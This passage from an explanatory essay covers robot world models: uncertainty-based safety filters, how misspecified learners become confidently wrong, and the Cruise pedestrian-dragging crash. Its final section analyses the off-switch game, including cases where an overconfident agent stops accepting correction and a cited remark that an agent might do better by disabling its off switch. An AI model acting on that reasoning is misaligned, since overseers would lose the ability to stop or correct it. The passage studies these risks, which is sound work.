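UNISafe halved the failures and still let the arm finish its task most of the time. It also reduced failures on a real arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen.

The calibration guarantees only that the alarm will rarely go off in familiar conditions. It doesn't limit how many dangers the alarm misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of them. In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of dangerous states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the ensemble classifies a situation as familiar, and their method assumes that no unknown disturbances occur.

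A novelty detector can also improve planning without a fallback. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct states from the training data, and penalised plans whose predicted states that network reconstructed badly. In a simulated cloth-handling task, this reduced the average final distance to the goal across five scenes from 9.2 to 5.4. But a larger penalty did not always give better results, and the method is biased against anything new, including better plans.

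### When rollouts drift back to familiar states

These methods work only if disagreement stays high while a rollout is going wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (April 2026) that it may not. They studied the type of world model used by earlier Dreamer agents, which compresses images into an internal state. Their four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different robots run or hop. They trained five models per task, each with an ensemble of five extra predictors, and produced 50-step rollouts. They then ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

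When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement among the predictors was high at first, as it should be. It then fell quickly to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in body position grew. Berger and colleagues show these results as curves and give no single effect size. They attribute the fall to the model pulling rollouts towards states that were common in training, where the predictors agree even though the real robot is in a different state.

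A similar model on the delivery robot might start a rollout on a steep ramp, which its logs barely cover, and drift within a few steps to a flat corridor. The networks' predictions agree for flat corridors, so the rest of the plan would carry almost no penalty. Familiar states also tend to be good ones, because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well. Over 5,000 rollouts per task, the models consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. They predicted reward accurately when they received real observations at every step.

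The result depends on the type of model. Berger and colleagues also examined an ensemble that works directly with joint positions and speeds. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the uncertainty correctly signalled a problem. MOPO, MOReL and Neubay were tested on models of that kind, and their success doesn't show that the same penalties will work for a robot that plans from camera images. Berger and colleagues are cautious about the pull towards familiar states, which they observed in plots of the rollouts but did not prove.

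Two other studies tested world models that, like RoboJEPA, make predictions from the features of a frozen image encoder. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement between five predictors ranked their errors fairly well for actions like those of a trained policy (correlation 0.68), but not for random actions (0.03). Disagreement is therefore likely to fail where a planner that samples random action sequences needs it most.

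Vakalis also shows that a prediction can look good overall and still contain an error. In three models of a simulated running robot, the robot's current speed could be read from the model's internal state. Yet when Vakalis briefly changed the motor commands, the models' predictions of the change in speed were less accurate than assuming no change. The predicted features as a whole still moved in nearly the right direction, because the part that encoded speed was wrong but too small to affect the overall direction much.

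### A slippery floor that lowered the alarm

*Nothing to Disagree About* comes closest to testing the case of the delivery robot on the mopped floor. It uses an ensemble of three predictors on Push-T, a block-pushing task. In each of 200 rollouts, the predictors saw the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. The simulator ran each rollout twice, once with a change in the physics partway through and once without. The table shows the factor by which the change multiplied each quantity.

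| Change | Error in the block's position | Gap between prediction and next observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm went off in only 2% of the slippery rollouts, fewer than if it had gone off at random 5% of the time. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

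The argument about two worlds doesn't fully explain this. Three consecutive images can show a block sliding on after a push, so the input contained evidence that the floor was slippery. But when the researchers altered parts of the input, they found that the predictors made no use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes. This is probably because friction never varied in the training data, so using that information would have done little to improve their predictions.

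A larger or more varied ensemble would not help if every member ignores the same evidence. Predictors might do better if they were trained under many levels of friction and used an object's recent response, as some legged robots' controllers are and do. The experiment covers one task, and its predictors had much less training than the published model they copy. But the gap between prediction and observation grew with every change in the table, and a robot can measure that gap without knowing the true physics.

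### Comparing the prediction with what happened

*When World Models Lie* builds a safety filter on that gap. Its first test uses the simulated car that speeds up in a slippery zone. The world model learned from 1,500 drives without such a zone. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of the score across the area showed no difference between inside and outside the zone.

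The car also crashed with a second method, ACoFi, which checks whether the safety score is consistent with the score the model predicts for the next step. Both scores came from the same wrong model, so they agreed, and the alarm stayed at zero for several steps. But the gap between the predicted and observed states jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

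The filter turns the gap into a safety margin with adaptive conformal inference, a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction collects past errors and finds a radius that, say, 80% of them fall within. If the future resembles the past, about 80% of new errors will fall within it too. The adaptive version adjusts the radius when that stops being true. At each time step, the filter does the following:

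1. It encodes the new camera image and measures the distance between the observed state and the predicted one.
2. It records a miss ($\text{miss}_t = 1$) if the distance is larger than the current radius, and a hit ($\text{miss}_t = 0$) otherwise.
3. It updates the share of misses it will aim for next, $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the long-run target and $\lambda$ the step size.
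4. It sets the new radius so that a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the errors so far falls within it, up to a fixed maximum.
5. It predicts the next state for the proposed action and searches within the radius for the nearby state with the worst safety score.
6. If that worst score is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

The experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so one miss cancels four hits and the long-run rate settles at one miss in five. Five misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to zero, and the radius then goes to its maximum. With a larger $\lambda$, the filter would react faster but the margin would swing more. The filter also starts with the maximum radius, because it has no errors to learn from yet.

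Gibbs and Candès prove that the rule works for any sequence of errors, however the world changes. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite, a miss is impossible, and $\alpha_t$ has to rise again. The reverse happens above one. Since $\alpha_t$ can't drift away, hits and misses must balance in the long run. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

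$$\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda},$$

which is $17/T$ with these settings. On a robot that updates 15 times a second, it takes 11 seconds to guarantee a share within 10 percentage points of the target and almost two minutes to guarantee one within 1 point.

This guarantee covers only an average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one. A delivery robot could meet the target even if every miss happened in the same wet corridor. The maximum radius weakens the guarantee further, because a large error can exceed that radius. With the settings from the hardware experiments, *When World Models Lie* guarantees only that in at least 75% of runs, the share of misses is at most 45% plus $17/T$, provided the runs resemble the calibration data. Such a loose limit on misses, which are not themselves accidents, gives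 little indication of how often accidents will happen.

### What the filter did on a robot arm

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact.

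In ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, while the other two prevented few. UNISafe probably did well because the ensemble's input includes the action, and the violent movement was unfamiliar. In the third condition, the model received images that were two-thirds of a second old. Each image looked normal, and the best of the other three filters prevented only half as many failures as the new filter.

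Replays can't show what happens after a filter steps in, because the recorded actions don't respond to it, so the researchers also ran a test in simulation. The arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while they delayed the images or changed the model's time step. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the two methods without an ensemble. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the arm stalled. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before the changes, because after it pulled the arm back to safety, the ordinary policy sometimes failed to resume from positions it had never trained on. For the delivery robot, avoiding an injury is usually worth leaving a trip unfinished.

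The filter can react only after an error becomes visible, and it needs a fallback that still works at that point. The simulated car met both conditions, since it sped up as soon as it entered the slippery zone and still had room to steer away. The delivery robot may meet neither. While it rolls over a mopped floor at a steady 2 metres per second, it moves as its model predicts. The error becomes visible only when the robot brakes for a pedestrian, and by then it is already using its fallback.

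The robot can get the warning earlier by testing the floor. If it brakes fully for a tenth of a second at the entrance to an empty corridor, it slows by about 0.6 metres per second on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one. Lighter braking might not reveal the difference, because even a wet floor has enough grip for it.

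## Why a learner can become certain of something false

An agent that notices its prediction was wrong still has to work out why, and it can choose only among the explanations its model allows. If the right explanation isn't among them, more evidence can make the agent more certain of a wrong one. Its own actions can then prevent it from seeing the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### The least bad hypothesis wins

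The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. A learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose half the pedestrians who meet the delivery robot in a narrow passage step aside. The robot's model includes only two possible rates, 30% and 60%, and initially gives them equal probability. Each time someone steps aside, the odds in favour of 60% double, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each time someone doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. One encounter of each kind therefore multiplies the odds by 8/7. After 100 typical encounters, 50 of each kind, the odds in favour of 60%, which is false, are $(8/7)^{50}$, or roughly 800 to 1, and after 200 they are about 630,000 to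 1.

Chance can delay this. The data still favour 30% in about one case in seven after 100 encounters, and in about one in 3,000 after 1,000 encounters.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general when the truth is excluded. Under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the starting beliefs and the real distribution of the observations. These are the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

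$$K(\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)},$$

where $Q(y)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$ and $Q_\theta(y)$ its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The divergence is about 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% one, in units called nats. The difference of 0.067 is the evidence that a typical observation adds, and after $t$ observations the odds are about $e^{0.067t}$.

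A more flexible model has the same problem if the truth still lies outside it. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. Most neural networks don't use Bayes' rule, but engineers train many world models by a method close to maximum likelihood, and Halbert White showed in 1982 that fitting a wrong model by maximum likelihood leads to the same least bad hypothesis.

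The robot's belief may also never settle. If its model allows only 40% and 60%, and both are equally far from the truth, the odds it assigns to them wander. After 10,000 encounters, it has about an 86% chance of being more than 99.9% sure of one or the other. Which one depends on luck and may change later.

A robot that expects 60% of people to step aside instead of 50% is not very wrong. The danger is greater when one hypothesis makes several claims at once, as a world model does. Suppose the robot also skids on one trip in 1,000, and its model allows these two hypotheses:

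- Half of pedestrians step aside, and the robot skids once in 100,000 trips.
- 60% of pedestrians step aside, and the robot skids once in 1,000 trips.

After 1,000 typical trips, with one encounter per trip and one skid in total, the odds are about 20 million to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that understates the chance of a skid a hundredfold. The skid is strong evidence against that hypothesis, but hundreds of ordinary encounters outweigh that evidence. The least bad hypothesis is the one that best predicts what usually happens, even if it badly understates the rare accidents that matter for safety.

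This problem arises only when the true theory is not among those the learner considers. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues avoids it by assuming that the true theory is included.

### Beliefs the agent never tests

So far, the data have not depended on what the robot does. In practice, an agent chooses much of what it observes, so it can stay wrong even when its model allows the right answer.

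The delivery robot knows from long experience that it arrives on time in 60% of trips through the station's main concourse. The side hall is better, at 75%, but the robot doesn't know this yet. Suppose it tries the side hall three times and from then on takes whichever route has the higher average. In about 16% of cases, at most one of the three trips will be on time, and the robot will go back to the concourse for good. Over ten thousand more trips, it will learn the concourse's on-time rate very precisely but learn nothing more about the side hall.

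Unjustified optimism tends to correct itself. If three lucky trips make a bad route look good, the robot keeps taking it and the route's average result falls, although the bad trips can do harm. Unjustified pessimism can last much longer because the robot avoids the action that would correct it. Pessimism is usually the safer error, but not when the avoided action is the safe one. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that an emergency stop will tip it over, the robot will swerve around pedestrians instead and never discover that it could have stopped.

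*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. It shows that the shop may never learn the truth, even if it follows the best possible policy, which counts the value of what it learns from each sale as well as the money. This happens when another experiment would cost more than the shop expects to gain from it, so the shop stops experimenting while its belief is still wrong.

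*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example. A seller knows that the share of customers who buy at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. If the seller thinks the second case has a probability of two thirds, the price with the highest expected revenue is 1. But at that price half the customers buy in either case, so their decisions give no evidence about which formula is right. The seller stays two-thirds sure of the second case forever and loses 6% to 8% of the possible revenue. The paper shows that a seller who always maximises the revenue from the next customer can get stuck in this way from other starting beliefs too.

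Other people's behaviour can help to keep a false belief in place. Game theorists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens, though not necessarily about what would happen otherwise. Suppose the delivery robot always waits at a cycle path because its model predicts that cyclists would not brake if it crossed. They would brake, but they expect the robot to wait, so they ride on. Each side correctly predicts what the other does every day, so a test of the robot's prediction error would find none.

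### When trying everything doesn't help

One might hope that an agent that keeps trying all its options would eventually put itself right. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show that a misspecified model can defeat this as well. They combine Berk's result with the idea that actions determine the data. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold together:

1. Its behaviour is the best available according to its beliefs.
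2. It believes only in hypotheses that fit the data from that behaviour as well as any hypothesis it allows.

For an agent that takes action $x$ a fraction $\sigma(x)$ of the time, the misfit in the second condition is

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\,K_x(\theta),$$

where $K_x(\theta)$ is the divergence for the outcomes of action $x$. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it at no cost. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of a Bayesian learner settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind.

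One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is pure luck, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor does. But in the instructor's model, the next performance equals the last one plus the effect of praise or criticism. Day after day, criticism therefore seems to work and praise seems to do harm. The error doesn't come from a lack of experiments, since the instructor uses both all the time. Criticising a good performance damages the instructor's reputation in proportion to how good it was. If the damage is twice that amount, the instructor ends up criticising about 81% of performances, when half deserve it. A robot that recalibrated its brakes after every unusually long stop would conclude, for the same reason, that recalibration works.

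In another example, a learner never settles on one action. A seller can charge 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20. The seller correctly assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the range of slopes it allows is too flat. After a long spell at 2, its best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would earn 100, so it raises the price. After a long spell at 10, its best-fitting line predicts higher earnings at 2, so it lowers the price again. In equilibrium the seller charges 10 about once in 36 times, and it keeps switching however much data it collects. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) later took up the hard question of whether a misspecified learner's behaviour converges at all.

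### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model trained on records of people at work can also become certain of something false. People often act on knowledge that the records leave out, so their recorded actions are clues to what they knew. When the agent picks the same action for its own reasons, the action is no longer such a clue, but the model still treats it as one.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whoever opens a box finds a prize. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses the model to choose. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. Once it has picked box 1, the model predicts with certainty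 that the prize is there, because nobody in the recordings ever opened the wrong box, but the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The delivery robot could make the same mistake about a wet floor. Suppose people drove it to collect its logs, and cleaners radioed them to say which corridors they had just mopped. The drivers went at 2 metres per second on dry floors and 1 on wet ones. The logs contain neither the radio messages nor any visible trace of water. Every logged stop from 2 metres per second took 34 centimetres. If the robot's planner later chooses that speed on a wet floor, the stop takes 102 centimetres, but the model still predicts 34 because its data includes that speed only on dry floors.

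The correction is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, which says nothing about the hidden state $\theta$ of the world. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta),$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$. If cleaners mop on half of all days, this gives a 50% chance that a fast stop will take 102 centimetres. Ordinary prediction would use $P(\theta \mid a)$ in place of $P(\theta)$, and that is where the delusion enters.

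The error can grow as the agent keeps acting. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent's model came from an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. If the agent treats its own pulls as evidence of which arm is best, each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so they double even when the agent pulls the arm and loses. In one run, the agent pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20 while winning only five times. Two of the three runs shown ended on a wrong arm. When the agent treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

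Recording more demonstrations doesn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events, because the hidden factor influenced all of them. They propose letting the agent act during training while an expert who knows the hidden state shows what they would have done. This resembles DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell extended to world models, and it also needs new data. How to solve the problem from a fixed set of recordings was still open when Ortega and colleagues wrote.

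In many tasks the delusion hardly matters, because the agent can observe what the expert knew. If the water showed up in the camera image, the model could use the image instead of the speed. So for past data to be enough, the logs need good coverage and must also include whatever the drivers based their decisions on, or the engineers must at least know what is missing. A similar problem arises when engineers retrain a model on records it helped to produce. Ortega and colleagues warn that this will only confirm the model's biases.

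### Predictions that ignore the action

Even complete recordings of experts cause another problem. Experts nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, so a model can predict what happens next without taking the action into account. Suppose drivers braked in 99 of every 100 recorded approaches to a pedestrian. A model that always predicts "the robot stops" is right 99% of the time, but it also predicts that the robot stops when a planner uses it to evaluate driving on.

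Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, found this in video models trained on successful demonstrations. Given an unusual command, such a model tends to show a plausible expert-like future anyway. They also prove a limit on what a model can learn from the data. They measure how much better it predicts the next state when it knows the action than when it doesn't, and show that this gain can't exceed

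$$I(A;\,S' \mid S),$$

the information that actions $A$ and next states $S'$ carry about each other in the data, given the current state $S$. This can't be larger than the variety in the actions themselves. A driver who brakes 99 times in 100 supplies at most 0.08 bits per approach, while one who brakes half the time could supply a full bit. Making the network bigger doesn't raise the limit.

Their method for raising it, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), uses a policy to collect new episodes. It rewards the policy for outcomes from which the action that led to them can be inferred, and for visiting states that are underrepresented in the data. They tested AIM on Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task. The table shows how well each model predicted the positions of the pusher and the block over 33 steps, measured as the share of each object's pixels predicted correctly. "Learner" means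 the behaviour of a weak policy trained by imitation, and "pushing away" means the behaviour of a policy that moves the block away from its target.

| Training data | Pusher, learner | Block, learner | Pusher, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 AIM episodes | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

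Training on a hundred times as many expert episodes barely improved predictions of the pusher's position, while adding 500 well-chosen episodes nearly doubled the accuracy of those predictions on the learner's behaviour. This is strong evidence that the kind of data matters more than the amount, but weaker evidence that the models became useful for planning. The pusher's position follows directly from the commands, but the task is about the block, and the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes still predicted the block best when the policy pushed it away. Adding variety alone did not work, as 500 episodes from a curiosity-driven method lowered the pusher prediction score on the learner's behaviour to 0.22.

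AIM supports collecting a limited amount of new training data before deployment. All of these experiments took place in simulation. On a real pavement, the robot would get the informative data only by not braking for a pedestrian.

### Is the model or the planner at fault?

When an agent fails, engineers may be unable to tell from its logs what to fix, however long they watch it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example that is easy to adapt to the delivery robot.

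Suppose the robot reaches a station gate where it can wait, take a ramp or call a lift. Its world model predicts that all three lead to a late delivery, and its limited planner compares only waiting with the ramp. So the robot waits, and is late every day, just as the model predicted. Calling the lift would always get the delivery there on time.

- If the ramp always works too, the model is at fault, because with a correct model the planner would have chosen the ramp.
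- If the ramp never works, the planner is at fault, because even with a perfect model it would have compared two bad options and ignored the good one.

The logs are the same in both cases and in every case between, where the ramp works some of the time and the planner causes only part of the loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the robot's own episodes can distinguish the two extremes better than a coin toss, even with infinitely many episodes and exact knowledge of how the planner and the model work. Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss can be wrong by half of the total loss.

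Sending the robot up the ramp a few times would mostly settle the question. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that differed only in one untried action. Attribution from passive records was right 50.25% of the time, and targeted tests raised this to 100%. Their general method compares three policies: the one the agent uses, the one its planner would choose with a correct model, and one known to be nearly the best. By their formula, estimating the model's share of the loss to within 10% of the maximum score, with 95% confidence, takes about 960 runs of each policy. But the method requires knowing what the planner would choose with a correct model, which the engineers often don't know.

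The theorem shows only that logs may fail to identify the fault. Real robots vary their behaviour, and that variation may include the test needed to identify it. The theorem still gives companies a good reason to run deliberate trials after a series of failures, before retraining anything, because a planner that trains against a misleading model can learn to repeat the mistake.

### A person under the car

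On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to establish the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. The taxi braked slightly, hit her, and then lost track of her. According to Carrier Management (2024), only her legs were still in view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped.

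According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company's cars would either stay where they were or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending partly on where the impact seemed to have been. The taxi classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so it moved off to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

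Pulling over is a sensible rule for a car that has been clipped from the side. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes it as a maneuver designed to improve safety, which went wrong because the taxi did not detect the person underneath. The taxi did have some evidence that she was there. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that her legs were partly visible to one of the cameras, and that the software had in effect lost the information that the taxi had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

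The taxi in this crash had run-time observations throughout, but it interpreted them through an account of events that left out the truth. Berk's theorem depends on this step, although the crash isn't an example of the theorem because it involved no learning over time. More observations of the same kind would not have helped unless "there is a person under the car" had been one of the possible explanations.

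A more cautious rule could have helped even if the car had no better explanation of the crash. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves after a crash with a pedestrian. Waiting blocks a lane for a few minutes, while moving can kill someone, so waiting is right even if it is unlikely that someone is trapped. Waiting would probably have helped here, because Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once.

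### Checking the model against the data

Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. A separate check can do this by testing how likely the observations would be if the favoured hypothesis were true. If 60% of pedestrians stepped aside, the robot would have less than a 3% chance of seeing 50 or fewer do so in 100 encounters, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing 500 or fewer do so in 1,000. A robot that ran this check after 1,000 encounters would detect that something was wrong, even though its odds in favour of 60% over 30% were by then extremely high.

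The check doesn't identify what is wrong, so someone has to come up with a better hypothesis, as the engineers did when they changed the equation in the straight-line model of stopping distance. The check also works only on data that the agent collects. The robot that always waits for cyclists would pass every check, because it correctly predicts what actually happens.

### Slower belief and wider hypotheses

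Another approach is to make the learner less sure of itself. In tempered updating, which the statistician Peter Grünwald has done much to develop, the learner raises the likelihood of each observation to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

$$\text{new belief} \;\propto\; \text{old belief} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, the robot's odds after 100 encounters are about 5 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. That leaves it much more open to correction if pedestrians change their habits. But tempering doesn't change which hypothesis is ahead, so after 1,000 encounters the odds are about 18 million to 1 in favour of a false value.

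Reducing $\eta$, the weight given to the data, helps more when a learner can choose between simple and complex models. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary updating can then get worse as data accumulate. They fitted curves on the assumption that every data point was equally noisy, when some were much noisier than others. As the sample grew, ordinary updating increasingly favored needlessly complex curves that predicted badly. Their method, SafeBayes, largely avoided this by choosing $\eta$ from the data. It is suited to cases where ordinary updating misses a good hypothesis the learner already has, not to cases where the learner has no good hypothesis.

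In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action with the best result under the worst distribution in the set.

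For example, the robot's hypothesis might be that between 40% and 70% of pedestrians step aside. Suppose that entering the passage saves 20 seconds if the pedestrian steps aside and loses 25 if the pedestrian does not. The robot that is certain of 60% expects to gain 2 seconds on average, so it enters, but it actually loses 2.5 on average. The robot that uses the range considers the worst case, 40%, in which entering would lose 7 seconds on average, so it waits.

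The set has to contain the truth, as with the proof for every friction value from 0.2 to 0.6. A range wide enough to include it may make the robot wait at every passage. Kosoy has proved learning guarantees for simple problems such as slot machines with imprecise odds. The theory is not yet a practical way to control a robot that plans from camera images.

### Testing on purpose

When a belief survives because the agent never tests it, the direct remedy is to test it. For the shop in their example, Harrison and colleagues describe two modified policies that avoid the uninformative price. They prove that the shop's total loss, compared with a seller who knows the truth, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. The delivery robot could take the side hall on one trip in 50. After 1,000 trips it would have 20 more results, typically 15 on time, enough to lift the hall's average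 above the concourse's.

Zhu and colleagues propose a rule for when to test. The agent departs from a known reference behaviour only if the advantage predicted by its world model is larger than a bound on the model's error for that comparison. Otherwise it keeps to the reference behaviour and gathers evidence about the alternative. In their small simulated worlds, this reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.1% of 11,520 decisions to 0.3%. The number of tests rises steeply for close comparisons, roughly quadrupling each time the advantage halves. The rule also needs a reference behaviour that is itself safe.

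Trying a side hall risks only a late delivery, but some false beliefs concern actions that nobody should try. Those beliefs have to be tested with a harmless substitute, such as the short burst of braking in an empty corridor. No company could let a taxi learn by experience what happens when it drives off with a person underneath. Engineers can find out with a dummy on a test track, but only if they realize that a person might be there.

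## Human correction when the agent's model of people is wrong

Better hypotheses and deliberate tests can improve an agent's predictions, but even accurate predictions don't show whether people want the outcome. Suppose the delivery robot can save four minutes by crossing a school playground. Its world model is perfect and predicts that the robot will touch nobody, but the school may still object to having a robot among the children at break. More physical data would not reveal the objection, because two schools with identical playgrounds can want different things. Human correction is therefore a separate input from data about how the world works.

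A robot can learn some of what people want by watching them, but one action often fits several motives. Suppose an operator steers the robot around a playground. This detour is the only good route if the operator wants to keep robots away from children, but a covered walkway along the playground's edge would be just as good if the operator only wants to avoid the gravel. If the robot starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, seeing the detour raises the probability of the first to only two thirds, even if the operator never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence in the true goal is limited in this way whenever every action that is best for that goal is also best for another goal.

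### A reason to let people decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows when an agent benefits from letting a person stop it. The agent aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good a proposed action is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the school doesn't mind it crossing the playground, in which case crossing is worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that the school does mind, in which case crossing is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The operator knows whether the school minds.

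- If the robot crosses without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it lets the operator decide, the operator allows the crossing only when it is worth +10, so the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring therefore gains 6. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action, the gain over the agent's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\right\}.$$

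The two terms here are 7 and 6. Neither can be negative, so an agent never does worse by deferring to someone who always decides correctly, as long as asking has no downside.

Now suppose the robot's model of people puts the chance that the school minds at only 0.001. The robot then expects a payoff of 9.97 from crossing without asking and 9.99 from deferring. If asking lowers the payoff by more than this 0.02 difference, for instance by taking up the operator's time, the robot crosses without asking. If the true chance is still 0.3, its average payoff is 1, when deferring would have given it almost 7. An agent that is confidently wrong about people thus loses its own reason to accept correction. Berk's theorem shows that ordinary learning can produce this much confidence when the learner's hypotheses leave out the truth.

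Human error makes overconfidence more dangerous. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7 - 13e$ to the robot with the correct beliefs, which is better than acting alone as long as the operator errs less than 46% of the time. The overconfident robot would stop deferring if the operator erred more than about once in 500 decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics.

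Sometimes the agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within reach of a toddler who is the only passenger in a self-driving car. They also warn against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it then does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their result assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information about what is wanted. If the agent has other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, consulting them, and then deciding for itself.

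### When the model leaves out something people care about

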